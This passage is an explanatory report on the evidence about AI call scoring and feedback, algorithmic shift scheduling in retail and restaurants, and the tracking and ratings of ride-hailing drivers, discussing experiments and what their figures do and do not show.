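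AI scoring's main advantage over a supervisor is that it can grade far more calls. Trainers at the European firm used to review three of the roughly 200 calls an agent took each month. Suppose the quality of one agent's calls has a standard deviation of 15 points out of 100 (an invented figure). The average of three calls will typically miss her true average by about 9 points, and the average of 200 by about 1. But averaging reduces only random errors. If the software regularly mistranscribes an agent's speech because of her accent, her score will be wrong however many calls it grades.

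The same score can lead to a coaching session, a place in a ranking or a written warning. Tsai's *AI-Powered Performance Feedback* distinguishes systems meant to develop workers from systems meant to control them, which tie scores closely to targets, pay and discipline. Tsai links control to stress and disengagement, but relies on case studies, which can't show that control causes either.

Firms also use recorded conversations for detection, feedback and assistance, which are easy to confuse. Detection checks whether an agent broke a rule or made a false report, and it changes behaviour because agents fear getting caught. Feedback tells the agent after the call how to do better, so any gain depends on the agent learning from it. Assistance suggests what to say during the conversation, which can help even an agent who learns nothing from it. Because these uses work differently, evidence that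 one is effective doesn't show that the others are.

### Checking for false reports

An American fundraising company ran a good test of detection long before AI scoring. Its callers asked people to donate to non-profits and earned a bonus when their pledges passed a target, so they could gain by recording pledges nobody had made. The company phoned some donors back to check. It treated a pledge as suspicious if the number was disconnected, or if the person denied pledging or had only wanted information. At the end of each week, it deducted bad pledges from the caller's incentive pay.

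Each check cost as much as the original call, so the chief executive wanted to know how few would be enough. *Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) analysed the experiment the company ran in 1994 at four of its 16 sites. The company checked 25% of pledges at all four, but showed callers and their supervisors only the number of bad pledges that a checking rate of 0, 2, 5 or 10% would have found. It assigned these rates to the sites at random and changed some of them partway through the 14-week experiment, without telling callers or supervisors.

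When callers saw no bad pledges reported, suspicious pledges rose by about 3 percentage points compared with a visible reporting rate of 25%. This was a large increase, given that the average before the experiment was about 2%. At roughly four pledges an hour, that is about one extra suspicious pledge per eight-hour shift. At a visible rate of 10%, the increase was between 0.2 and 0.7 points. This estimate is less reliable than the random comparison because it relies partly on earlier periods, when the company cut the rate at every site at once.

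The true checking rate at the four sites never changed, so callers were responding to the results they saw. Scores that callers never see should therefore have no deterrent effect. If checking one pledge in ten deters almost as well as checking one in four, grading every call may add little deterrence, even though software makes it cheap.

Many callers did not exploit the lack of checks. At the site with no visible checks, 16 of the 39 callers in the researchers' sample recorded more suspicious pledges the following week. Callers' opinions of the company affected the size of the increase. For each suspicious pledge they got away with in the first week, callers with a poor opinion of the company made about 1.6 more the next week, and those with a good opinion made about 0.9 more. Over the whole experiment, the average was closer to 0.5.

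Callers who expected to have trouble finding an equivalent job also responded more strongly than others. Efficiency-wage theory predicts the opposite, since these callers had more to lose from dismissal. But the company rarely punished a few suspicious pledges with anything worse than a deduction, so dismissal may have been too unlikely to matter.

False pledges also inflate recorded output. If the company had judged its checks by the number of recorded pledges, it might have concluded that checking lowers productivity. In fact, the checks only removed donations that nobody intended to make. As with the restaurants' theft software, the gain from detection depends on how much dishonesty already existed.

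### Feedback from AI, and the effect of knowing about it

Omega Corp compared feedback from AI and from managers in a test with 265 debt collectors, who were about 20 years old on average and had been in the job for about three months. For a month, each made 100 calls a day to overdue borrowers whom the company assigned at random. Every day they received an email that listed mistakes from the previous day's calls and suggested better wording. AI wrote the emails for half of the collectors, and experienced managers wrote them for the rest. Both reviewed five calls per employee per day, although the AI could have reviewed all 100.

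To separate the deployment effect from the disclosure effect, the company also randomised the author stated in each email. Some employees thought a manager had written feedback that came from AI, and others thought AI had written feedback that came from a manager. The managers didn't know about the mislabelling either.

| Average collected per employee per day (local currency) | Employees believed a manager wrote the feedback | Employees believed AI wrote the feedback |
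|---|---|---|
| A manager wrote it | 10,489 | 9,994 |
| AI wrote it | 11,882 | 11,212 |

The deployment effect appears within each column, where AI feedback raised collections by 13.3% on the left and 12.2% on the right. The disclosure effect appears within each row, where believing that AI wrote the feedback lowered collections by 4.7% in the top row and 5.6% in the bottom. After combining the groups, Tong and colleagues estimated a deployment effect of 12.9% and a disclosure effect of −5.4%.

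The net effect was positive because the better feedback raised performance more than telling employees it came from AI lowered it. When a company replaces managers' feedback with AI feedback and tells employees, performance rises from 10,489 to 11,212, a gain of 6.9%. If the company hides the change, the gain is 13.3%. Disclosure therefore removes almost half of the gain, which gives employers a financial reason not to tell employees. Tong and colleagues accept that employees have a right to know. Keeping the change secret for years would also be much harder than keeping it secret for a month.

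The AI's feedback was more detailed than the managers'. It pointed out about 24 mistakes per email, compared with 11 from managers, and offered nearly two suggestions for each mistake, compared with just over one. Employees who received the AI's feedback also corrected more of their mistakes than those who received managers' feedback, although they had more to correct.

The AI label made employees trust the feedback less and worry more that AI would replace them. But the content of the feedback affected even trust more than the label did. On the researchers' survey scale, employees rated AI-written feedback 4.7 points higher than managers' feedback, while the AI label lowered ratings by only 0.8 points. Collections fell only among employees with less than four months in the job. Tong and colleagues suggest giving AI feedback to veterans and human feedback to novices, but no employee in the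 experiment had been there longer than seven months.

The experiment compared AI feedback with managers' feedback and had no group without monitoring, so the 12.9% figure doesn't measure the effect of surveillance. The managers who gave feedback couldn't dismiss or promote anyone, so the experiment tested coaching. The outcome, money recovered from borrowers, matters to a lender but doesn't show whether the borrowers could afford to pay. Previous collections, the source of the feedback and a few other details about each employee explain 96% of the variation in what employees collected, which is unusually high for a job where borrowers decide whether to pay. This is a good reason to want a replication before relying on the exact percentages.

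### Newer studies of AI feedback

Omega's software used Word2Vec, which represents each word with the same set of numbers whatever sentence it appears in. Tong and colleagues submitted their paper in July 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. Today's language models can process a whole conversation, so their feedback may well be better. The disclosure effect could also have become stronger or weaker now that many workers use AI themselves.

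The European study is more recent, though its software still wasn't generative AI. Throughout the study, the software scored all agents' calls and only the trainers' access to the results changed, so the study separates the effect of feedback from the effect of recording. The trainers of two teams got access in May 2023, those of two more teams in July, and the last in November, after the study had ended. They used the results in their existing one-to-one sessions, held about every two weeks.

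In the researchers' preferred estimate, handling time (talking, silence and time on hold) fell by about 60 seconds a call, or 9%. That saves an agent with 200 calls a month more than three hours. Agents with up to four months' experience improved by 17%, partly because they put customers on hold for less time while looking for answers. More experienced agents improved by 7% and used fewer filler words and hedges.

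The 9% gain isn't a 9% rise in productivity, because agents answered only incoming calls and on average took no more of them per day than before. They could use the extra time for emails and paperwork, but Fouarge and colleagues did not measure that work. Customer satisfaction rose by about 5%, which suggests that agents weren't simply rushing callers. But that increase is barely distinguishable from chance, and customers rated only 7% of calls. The study covers just five teams with one trainer each, so an unusually good trainer could explain some of the gain.

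New agents benefited most at this firm, while at Omega they were the ones who reacted badly to the AI label. The trainers may explain the difference, because new agents may have the most to learn from AI feedback but still prefer to hear it from a person. Tong and colleagues had suggested that managers could pass on the AI's findings in person, and the European trainers did much the same without hiding the software. They decided which results to share and sometimes showed agents charts of their own progress. In interviews, agents said they welcomed this.

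Studies that rank workers by performance disagree about who gains. In *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence Feedback for Worker Productivity*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2024) ran a large randomised experiment on an "AI supervisor" that collects data on sales workers and gives them feedback. Bottom-ranked workers became more productive, while top-ranked workers became less productive, largely because they engaged customers less efficiently. GPS tracking of salespeople in China had similar effects on weak and strong performers.

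The American Marketing Association's *Coaching Sales Agents* (2020) describes randomised experiments with AI coaches at two financial technology companies. The Fox School of Business' *The impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI) coaches on sales agents* reports that middle-ranked agents gained most in these experiments, so a firm can't assume that AI feedback will help its weakest staff. Fouarge and colleagues suggest that workers who use AI tools directly can suffer from information overload, which a trainer would help prevent by picking out a few points.

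The number of calls can also fall while their quality improves. *Algorithmic Supervisor and Employee Performance* (Gu, Li and Zhang, 2025) studied an outbound call centre that began replacing human supervisors in September 2019 with software that gave agents feedback in real time. Across 220,085 calls, the number of customers served fell by 15.8%, but the number of satisfied customers rose by 14.9%.

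Whether this made the agents more productive depends on how much a served but unsatisfied customer is worth. Suppose the agents used to serve 100 customers and satisfy 50 of them (invented figures). After the change, they would serve about 84 and satisfy 57. The total value of their work would rise only if an unsatisfied customer were worth less than about a third as much as a satisfied one. That seems likely for a complaints line but may not be true for a sales line, since an irritated customer can still buy. Gu and colleagues compared the three months before the change with the three months after it, so anything else that changed that autumn could also have contributed to the results.

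### Help during the conversation

Companies can also use conversation records to raise output without scoring agents. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant followed each customer chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use or ignore. Agents with access to it resolved 15% more problems per hour on average.

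Problems resolved per hour is a better measure of productivity than handling time, because it doesn't count quick conversations that solve nothing. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and did better work. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

A model like this can learn from past conversations what good agents do and pass it on to weaker ones. The company needs records for this, as it would for scoring, but it doesn't need to grade anyone. The 15% gain is therefore evidence that the records are valuable, but it doesn't support ranking or disciplining agents.

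Coaching may speed agents up about as much as the assistant does. Fouarge and colleagues point out that the assistant reduced chat time by 8.5%, close to the 9% fall in handling time at the European firm. The comparison is rough because one company's agents typed and the other's talked. If it holds, a firm could choose between assistance and coaching on other grounds, such as cost or what its agents prefer.

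### Working for an AI judge

At Omega, believing that AI had written the feedback was enough to change people's work. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, tested whether an AI judge has a similar effect. In November 2024, they recruited 208 people online to write captions for 20 photographs each. A caption that ranked in the top 30% for its photograph earned a dollar. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either ChatGPT or a graduate student as a judge, and told them which.

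People with the AI judge wrote an average of 251 characters per caption, compared with 229 for the others, and took 85 seconds over each one instead of 94. They also pasted text into 20% of their captions, about twice as often as the others, which suggests they used outside tools, including AI, more.

It is less clear whether their captions were worse. ChatGPT and three graduate students graded every caption, regardless of who its official judge was. On average, ChatGPT gave the captions written for an AI judge lower marks than the others (6.05 versus 6.32 out of 9), but the graduate students gave them slightly higher marks (5.07 versus 4.97).

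Length explains much of the disagreement. The graduate students gave roughly one extra point for every 100 characters, so the 22 extra characters should have earned about 0.22 points, but the captions earned only 0.10 more. So for captions of the same length, the students also preferred those written for a human judge. This difference in quality is small. Almog and colleagues put it at between 12 and 21% of a standard deviation, depending on who graded and how. The longer captions might suit an employer who pays for detailed descriptions, but not one who wants short, polished ones.

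The graduate students gave pasted captions higher marks, so outside tools don't explain the lower quality. Participants with a human judge said a high score would please them more, so they may have taken more care to win a person's approval.

AI grading cost $11.67 plus a day of programming, while the three graduate students cost $6,480. For 4,160 captions, that is less than a third of a cent per caption for the AI, excluding the programming, and about $1.56 for the students. At those prices, a firm could accept slightly worse grading and still save money.

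In this experiment, though, the human judges and the AI both graded every caption. A call-centre supervisor listens to only a few calls, so switching to AI changes both who grades the work and how much of it gets graded. Some agents might take more care over calls that nobody used to hear, which could offset the effect Almog and colleagues found.

### What a call score leaves out

The multitasking problem arises when a call score omits something valuable. *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* gives a simple example from outside call centres. Researchers hired students to identify euro coins and checked some of the students' work for mistakes. Checking improved accuracy only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh. The researchers did not check or reward punctuality, and checking for mistakes made the students substantially less punctual whatever the penalty.

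Handling time doesn't measure what happens after the call. Suppose one agent spends six minutes on each call, but 30% of her customers have to ring again, while another spends eight minutes and only 4% ring again (invented figures). If repeat calls take as long and fail as often, the first agent needs about 8.6 minutes per solved problem and the second about 8.3. A score based on handling time would wrongly rank the first agent higher. The European firm didn't track how many problems agents resolved, because agents eventually dealt with almost all of them, with help if necessary. So the study can't show whether shorter calls led to more repeat calls.

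AI scoring can also mark agents down for admitting uncertainty. The European software counted hedges such as "I think" as poor communication, and experienced agents used them less after the coaching. This is an improvement if an agent knew the answer and only sounded unsure. But if she was unsure about a customer's pension, the hedge was accurate, and sounding confident may lead the customer to make a bad decision. Telling these cases apart requires knowing whether her answer was correct, as well as how she phrased it.

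Hold time has a similar problem, because agents often put customers on hold to ask a colleague. A short hold looks efficient even if the agent guessed instead of asking. The colleague who answers gets no credit in her own score, so if she is under pressure to improve it, she has a reason to stop helping.

These omissions may have done little harm at the European firm because the agents never had direct access to the data and the trainers decided what to discuss. A trainer who sees a 20-minute call can listen to it and find that the customer had just lost her husband. If the firm sent warnings automatically to agents with long calls, somebody would have to notice the mistake and withdraw the warning.

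## Algorithmic scheduling of shifts

Scheduling software controls workers' time, not their effort, and is meant to save money by cutting paid hours when staff have little to do. But in the best experiment on the subject, Gap stores sold more with fewer paid hours after managers made shifts steadier than the software had.

### From a forecast to a shift

Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, describe how large retailers usually build a schedule. To plan week 20, for example, the finance department takes a shop's sales or customer numbers from week 20 of the previous year and adjusts them for trends and the weather. A formula converts this forecast into hours of labour. Scheduling software then assigns those hours to staff who have said they are available, starting with full-timers and spreading the rest across part-timers.

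Newer programs do this in finer detail. Logile, a company that sells scheduling software, advertises forecasts for each task in 15-minute intervals. In a made-up example, a shop expects 24 customers between 5:00 and 5:15, and one assistant can serve eight in that time, so the shop needs three assistants. By 6:00 it may need only one. But workers are unlikely to come in for a 45-minute shift, and they need breaks and rest between shifts, so the program searches for workable shifts that meet the forecast at the lowest cost. Managers may add, extend or cancel shifts as the day approaches.

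Scheduling shifts doesn't require information about effort. An assistant who tidies shelves all afternoon can get the same shifts as one who looks at her phone, so the moral hazard argument for monitoring doesn't apply. If the software removes an hour in which an assistant would have had nothing to do, the shop sells as much with less labour, so productivity rises.

Some of the saving may only be a transfer from workers to employers, though. Many retailers used on-call shifts, which a manager could cancel a few hours before they started. The worker had to keep her afternoon free either way, but the shop paid her only if it was busy. When it was quiet, her afternoon was still wasted, and she bore the loss instead of the shop.

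### Where the saving runs out

In this invented example, a shop sells $40,000 of goods a week and keeps 40% of that after paying its suppliers. It pays for 400 hours of work a week at $20 an hour. New scheduling software cuts the hours by 5%, which saves $400 a week. But more staff quit, which costs $100 a week, and hurried or inexperienced assistants make pricing and stock errors that cost another $60. The net saving is $240 a week.

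Each dollar of lost sales costs the shop 40 cents, so the shop breaks even if understaffing cuts its weekly sales by $600, or 1.5%.

| Sales lost to understaffing | Change in sales per paid hour | Change in weekly profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +5.3% | +$240 |
| 1.5% | +3.7% | $0 |
| 3% | +2.1% | −$240 |
| 5% | 0% | −$560 |

If the shop loses between 1.5% and 5% of its sales, it loses money even though its sales per hour rise. A manager who judged the software by sales per hour would therefore keep it.

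The break-even point depends heavily on the margin. A supermarket with a 20% margin could lose 3% of its sales before the same software stopped paying for itself, so thin staffing is less risky there than in a shop that sells expensive clothes at large mark-ups.

### Steadier shifts at Gap

Gap's experiment ran from November 2015 to August 2016 in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago. Williams and colleagues put 19 stores in the treatment group and nine in the control group. They assigned 25 stores at random and kept the other three, which had helped develop the changes, in the treatment group.

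Managers in the treatment stores tried to give each person similar shifts every week, with standard start and end times. They offered some part-timers a loose guarantee of at least 20 hours, and staff could swap shifts through an app. Thirteen of the stores also received extra staff hours.

*Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) reports that productivity, measured as sales per hour of labour, rose by 5.1%, as sales rose by 3.3% and labour fell by 1.8%. The 2018 report had put the rise in median sales at 7%, but the later estimate is safer because it counts every store in its assigned group, whether or not the manager carried out the changes. The Gap stores sold more with fewer hours of labour, whereas cutting hours in the invented shop reduced sales.

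The extra staff probably explain little of this. They cost Gap about $31,200 in total, or less than $50 a week for each treatment store. Based on the 2018 figures, a 3.3% rise in sales is worth roughly $2,000 a week per store.

The stores introduced the other changes together, so it is harder to say which of them mattered. Schedules became only slightly steadier. In the best quarter, the chance that two of a worker's shifts fell at the same time of day was 66% in treatment stores and 62% in control stores. Between January and August 2016, 41% of shifts started or ended at least 15 minutes away from the posted time when the changes were in force, compared with 46% when they were not. A 5% gain from such a small improvement is surprising, and the result needs repeating elsewhere because the study had only nine control stores.

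Still, there are plausible reasons for a gain. Overall turnover did not fall, but fewer experienced staff left, and experienced staff tend to know where the stock is. Managers said people arrived on time more often when they could catch the same bus every day. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* attributes the labour savings to greater effort and less lateness. Shift swapping may also have contributed, because staff worked an average of an hour less than scheduled in weeks when they used the app. They chose to give up the shifts, but about half of the part-timers in both groups wanted more hours, so the lower wage bill was not purely a gain for them.

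Steadier shifts don't have to leave a shop short of staff on busy days, because changes in customer traffic explained only 30% of the weekly variation in Gap's payroll hours. Store managers blamed head office for much of the rest, including changes that even an accurate forecast of customer demand would not have prevented. One manager expected a delivery of 250 boxes and got 11. Another had four days' notice of a visit by senior executives and added 100 to 150 hours of work to prepare for it.

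Gap's program kept producing schedules for both groups in the experiment, and managers in the treatment group usually overrode part or all of them. The experiment therefore did not compare software with scheduling by hand. It also did not test advance notice, because Gap had just ended on-call shifts and required two weeks' notice in all its American stores. The result is evidence against how Gap used its software, not against forecasting demand.

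### Extra shifts and late finishes in restaurants

The harm from a late schedule change seems to depend on how late it comes. In *Call to Duty*, Kamalahmadi, Yu and Zhou (2021) examined 1,444,044 transactions from 25 restaurants in an American casual-dining chain. Servers got their schedules a week ahead. Managers sometimes added an extra shift later, mostly with two days' notice, or asked servers on the day to stay past the end of their shift.

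Yu's *How to design predictable scheduling laws* (Brookings) reports that the extra shifts had no average effect on the size of customers' bills. But when servers stayed late, bills were about 4.4% smaller than on regular shifts. Servers made less effort to suggest a dessert or a more expensive dish, though meals took just as long.

Yu's explanation is that extra shifts averaged six hours, long enough to earn worthwhile money, while staying late added only two and a half hours and disrupted the evening. The response also varied with ability. The best salespeople sold 4.3% more per bill on extra shifts than on regular ones, and the weakest sold 1.9% less.

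The researchers compared each server with herself and adjusted for the time of day, the size of the party and how many customers she had already served. However, managers keep people late when the restaurant is busier than expected, which could itself change what customers spend. The researchers used a statistical correction for this, but it is less convincing than random assignment would have been.

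Keeping someone late can still be worthwhile despite the 4.4% loss. If a restaurant is short of a server, one who sells $96 of food instead of her usual $100 is much better than nobody. The loss is a reason to schedule slightly more people in advance, which would raise expected profit by up to 1%, according to the researchers' model. If that means net profit, a restaurant with sales of $40,000 a week and a 4% margin would gain at most $16 a week. On this evidence, the restaurants had little to gain by changing, but the study covers only immediate effects, so it leaves out anyone who quit because of the late finishes.

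### Managers who override the software

Managers often know things that a scheduling program does not take into account. Gap's software treated staff as interchangeable, so it could leave a shop without anyone who was good on the till. Its schedules also took a long time to fix. One manager spent three or four hours a week on the schedule before the experiment, and an hour and a half once shifts were steadier. That time never appeared as a cost of the software.

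Kwon (2024), in *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, examines how managers can raise a store's labour productivity by overriding an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules staff. In another chapter, Kwon argues that inconsistent schedules can increase lateness and absence, which would reduce the benefit of matching staff to demand. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, a large field experiment in stock control, similarly supports the view that better forecasts need not produce higher profits.

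But managers can also override software for their own benefit. Amazon has been testing programs that move warehouse workers between tasks during a shift. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese news article based on Business Insider's reporting, describes internal documents and messages about managers who ignored the programs' recommendations or asked engineers to switch the automation off. Some wanted to keep more people in their own area to protect its output. A manager whose superiors judge her by her department's results has reason to keep extra staff, even when this wastes labor the warehouse could use elsewhere.

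In its planning documents, Amazon named enforcing the software's decisions as the final goal for 2026. The company says that managers still make the final decisions, that it is testing the software at only a few American sites, and that the documents reflect an early stage of the pilot.

Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) reports that the documents projected annual savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million. Amazon disputes both figures. The savings come to about $28 an hour, close to what an hour of warehouse labour might cost, so the dollar figure seems to be the labour cost of the hours saved, with nothing deducted for work that goes undone.

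According to one of the documents, Amazon could not measure the algorithm's accuracy unless managers had to follow it. That is partly right, because nobody can tell how well a recommendation works if managers ignore it. But if managers always had to follow it, there would be no overrides left for comparison. Amazon could enforce the recommendations on randomly chosen days and compare output on those days with output on other days, for the whole warehouse and not just the department that kept or lost the workers.

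### Why firms keep schedules that cost them sales

Steadier shifts paid off at Gap, which raises the question of why retailers had not already adopted them. Williams and colleagues argue that firms see the savings from unstable schedules but miss most of the costs. Gap's head office set each store's weekly hours, and when a store went over, an email to the whole district highlighted its name in red. No email reported the sales lost when nobody could find a customer's size.

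Lost sales are also hard to detect. In a hypothetical shop whose weekly sales typically vary by 10% either side of their average, a manager would need more than a year and a half of records from before a scheduling change, and as many from after it, to distinguish a 3% loss from chance. The wage saving, by contrast, appears in the first week. A chain with hundreds of shops could get an answer much faster by changing the schedules in some of them, but only if somebody at head office suspects a loss.

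Sales forecasts can hide the sales lost to understaffing. If a shop has too few staff one Saturday and sells $9,000 of clothes instead of $10,000, the software will start from $9,000 when it plans the same Saturday next year. It will schedule too few staff again, and the shop will sell about $9,000, which makes the forecast look accurate.

Staff turnover is easier to measure than to explain. Gallino and Apaolaza (2026), in *The Solution to Service-Worker Churn*, analysed 280 million shifts worked by 1.3 million people at 20 American retail chains. Chains that gave two to three weeks' notice of shifts lost about 5% of their staff a month, while those that gave less than a week lost 7 to 8%. In a shop with 20 employees, about 12 people would leave in a year at the lower rate and about 18 at the higher one.

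Chains that give more notice may also pay better or have better managers, so notice may not explain the whole difference. At two of the 20 chains, scheduling had almost no relationship with turnover. Judged on profit alone, a retailer like those two might be right to keep its unstable schedules.

Williams and colleagues go further and call firms' commitment to unstable scheduling an "organizational failure". Their account of the causes comes largely from store managers, who had reason to blame head office. Another explanation, less flattering to firms, is that some know about the harm and accept it, because cutting hours helps them meet a quarterly profit target and much of the harm falls on staff. The Gap results fit organizational failure better, since the company was losing sales as well as inconveniencing its workers.

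### Laws on notice and late changes

According to Harvard Kennedy School, ten American cities and states have introduced predictable-scheduling laws, often called fair workweek laws, over the last decade. These laws typically require employers to post schedules in advance, often by two weeks, and to pay extra for late changes. Most focus on retail and food service (Shift Project, 2026).

The largest evaluation, *Fair Workweek Laws in the U.S.* (Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez, 2026), used a difference-in-differences comparison. Its sample covered more than 87,000 hourly workers at 217 large employers between 2017 and 2023 (Maurer, 2026, *Study Finds Fair Workweek Laws Improve Schedule Predictability*). The laws brought longer notice, more rest between shifts and fewer last-minute changes, and the researchers found no sign that employers made other parts of the job worse to compensate. Results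 differed considerably between places, which the researchers take as a sign that local enforcement matters.

Compliance with Fair Workweek laws is sometimes weak. Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers’ and managers’ experiences with Fair Workweek laws can inform enforcement* describes managers who offered workers inducements to accept schedule changes but still considered the workers' agreement completely voluntary.

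Employers have warned that fair workweek laws would lead to job losses. Upjohn Institute's *Do fair workweek laws affect labor markets?* (2025) reports that New York City's law for fast-food chains did not hurt employment. Schneider, Bruey and Harknett's *How Well is Fair Workweek Working?* (2026) reviews the rigorous studies and finds no conclusive evidence that the laws reduced jobs or working hours. This does not show that the laws did no harm, particularly because several took effect at times that made their effects hard to measure. Kwon and Ananth Raman dropped Chicago and Philadelphia from their evaluation after reviewers objected that those laws had started during the pandemic.

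Data on jobs and hours don't measure sales per hour, so these results neither confirm nor contradict the Gap experiment. Kwon's dissertation suggests that flexible scheduling may be an important source of stores' labour productivity, in which case a strict law could lower productivity. But the extra pay for late changes also partly corrects the accounting problem at Gap. A manager who extends a shift at the last minute now sees a charge on the payroll, where previously the only effects were a less attentive assistant and perhaps a lost sale.

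Based on the restaurant results, Yu suggested that lawmakers require a few days' notice instead of two weeks, since servers sold no less when they learned of a shift about two days ahead. New York City already requires only 72 hours' notice for retail workers. A shorter notice period would let employers keep most of their flexibility while losing few sales, but a parent may need more than two days to find childcare, and the size of a customer's bill doesn't measure that difficulty.

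## Tracking, ratings and pay-setting in gig work

A ride-hailing app can raise productivity by finding a driver her next passenger sooner, or by getting her to drive better. There is good evidence that ratings and feedback improve driving, but much less that they increase the number of trips a driver completes per hour, which probably depends more on how well the app matches drivers with passengers.

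### How a ride app controls the work

When a driver logs in, her phone starts sending her location to the platform, and the software offers her a trip nearby. She accepts or declines, and her answer counts towards her acceptance rate. During the trip, the phone's sensors record speed, braking and whether she picks up the phone. Afterwards, the passenger rates her from one to five stars. According to Stanford University's *How Uber steers its drivers toward better performance* (2025), Uber warns a driver after a run of low ratings and sends her links to advice, and if she doesn't improve enough she risks deactivation, which means losing access to the app.

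Drivers interviewed for *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) suspected that the app sent fewer offers to anyone who had just turned some down. One said he therefore accepted jobs that didn't suit him. The drivers had no way to check, but a suspicion like this can influence behaviour even if it is wrong.

Uber used to calculate drivers' pay from a trip's distance and duration. In many places an algorithm now sets the pay for each trip, and the platform learns whether the offer was high enough from whether the driver accepts it.

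Some delivery companies also use tracking to set what they pay contractors. In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), the legal scholar Veena Dubal describes AI cameras in vans that deliver for Amazon. The drivers work for small firms that depend on Amazon for business and rely on its bonuses to cover repairs and wages. The cameras penalised some drivers when another car cut in front of them, which could cost the firm its bonus. Those penalties depended on other people's driving, so they gave the drivers little reason to drive more safely.

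### What counts as productivity when waiting is unpaid

The relevant measures of a driver's productivity are trips per hour logged in, the share of that time spent with a passenger, and ride quality. The first two depend heavily on how many other drivers are logged in.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 drivers complete 200 trips an hour. The platform recruits 25 more drivers, cars arrive sooner, and passengers order 210 trips an hour. Trips per driver-hour fall from 2 to 1.68, a drop of 16%. The platform still gains, because it earns a commission on the ten extra trips and doesn't pay drivers for the time they spend waiting. A warehouse that hired 25 packers it didn't need would have to pay their wages.

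In 2021 Britain's Supreme Court upheld a tribunal's view that Uber drivers are working whenever they are logged in and available. Uber still pays them only for driving to passengers and carrying them. Between 2020 and 2024, the drivers studied by Binns and colleagues averaged £29.46 for each hour of this paid work but £15.98 for each hour they were logged in and available, before fuel, insurance and other costs. The ratio of the two figures suggests that they spent a little over half of their available time on work that Uber paid for.

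### Matching and monitoring

On a ride app, coordination mostly means matching drivers with passengers. Monitoring means observing how a driver behaves and attaching some consequence to it. The same GPS signal can serve both purposes, since it shows which car is nearest and whether the driver took the long way round.

The best evidence on monitoring concerns taxi drivers' detours. In *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?*, Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi (2021) compared taxi and Uber trips with the same starting point, destination and time. On metered airport routes, taxi drivers went an average of 8% further than Uber drivers, and the detours were longer still with passengers from out of town. The longer routes generally took more time, so the taxi drivers weren't simply avoiding traffic.

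The pattern of detours fits moral hazard much better than it fits Uber drivers being more honest or having better navigation. Taxi drivers didn't take longer routes on airport trips with a flat fare, where a detour earns nothing, or on short trips within Manhattan, where they could soon pick up another passenger. The researchers also followed drivers who switched from taxis to Uber.

The study can't separate the effect of tracking from that of ratings or an easy way to complain, because Uber's app combines all three. Uber drivers also took longer airport routes when surge pricing, which raises fares at busy times, made the extra distance more valuable. Dowlatabadi was affiliated with Uber, though the surge-pricing finding is not favorable to the company.

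A detour makes a taxi driver look more productive when productivity is measured by fare income, because the passenger pays for the extra miles, but it slightly reduces the number of trips she completes per hour. Suppose a trip takes 15 minutes by the best route and the driver then spends another 15 minutes waiting and driving to her next passenger, so she completes two trips an hour. If detours make each trip 8% longer, they add 1.2 minutes per trip and she completes about 1.92 trips an hour. Monitoring that ended the detours would then raise her trips per hour by 4%.

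Better matching could achieve the same 4% gain by cutting the gap between trips from 15 minutes to 13.8. If it cut the gap to 10 minutes, she would complete 2.4 trips an hour, 20% more than before. Preventing detours would help only on trips where drivers would otherwise take them, whereas shorter gaps help on every trip. The figures are invented, but they show why much of a platform's advantage could come from matching. Similarly, the large gain in Hubbard's study of trucks came from better dispatching.

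An experiment could test how much monitoring adds by keeping the dispatch system the same for all drivers but removing warnings and the threat of deactivation for some. A platform might reasonably worry about passengers' safety during the trial.

### Feedback from phone sensors

Ratings and warnings may still be worthwhile if they improve the ride. Athey, Castillo and Chandar (2024), in *Service Quality on Online Platforms*, measured this directly with phone-sensor data from about 6.9 million UberX rides near downtown Chicago in early 2017. Drivers for UberX, Uber's main service, need a licence and a background check but no professional training.

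Passengers gave higher ratings to smooth, steady trips on which the driver left the phone alone. The ratings therefore partly reflected how well drivers drove, although passengers also rewarded short trips and convenient pick-ups. After a single warning about low ratings, drivers used their phones less, drove more steadily and took more efficient routes. These improvements continued after Uber told them they were no longer at risk.

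Some of that improvement might have happened without a warning, because a driver is most likely to get one after an unusually bad spell. The researchers also ran a randomised experiment, which avoids this problem. Uber already sent its drivers a weekly summary of their driving. In the experiment, some drivers got a more detailed dashboard covering individual trips. They improved more than the control group, and the worst tenth of drivers improved most.

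The phones recorded both groups, so the experiment measured the effect of more detailed feedback. The Kenyan herding experiment similarly measured the effect of calls about quality. Athey told Stanford University that drivers may not realise they brake harder than other people. If the gain came mainly from making drivers aware of this, a platform could achieve it by showing them their own data, without using the data to threaten them.

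A comparison with taxis makes it harder to judge the value of threatening drivers over their ratings. Passengers in Chicago could also order a licensed taxi through Uber's app. The taxi drivers had taken a two-week course and passed an exam, and they did not face warnings or risk deactivation because of their ratings. UberX drivers did better on speeding, sudden braking and convenient pick-ups, while taxi drivers used their phones less and took quicker routes. The two groups were roughly equal on the measures passengers cared about most.

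An earlier draft, *Service Quality in the Gig Economy* (2019), concluded that UberX drivers were better, but the later conclusion that UberX and taxi drivers are roughly equal is safer to use. Rough equality could mean that monitoring can replace training and licensing, which would save new drivers time and money. It could also mean that most people drive about this well regardless of monitoring, training or licensing. Taxi drivers also differ from UberX drivers in age, income and financial incentives, so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

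Better driving improves the quality of the service, and fewer accidents would save lives and money. But the Chicago study was not designed to measure trips per hour, so it doesn't show that monitoring helps drivers complete more trips.

### What freelancers want in return for monitoring

Many freelance platforms offer monitoring software like the kind used in the Upwork experiment. The software had no average effect on output in that experiment, but monitoring could also affect who gets hired.

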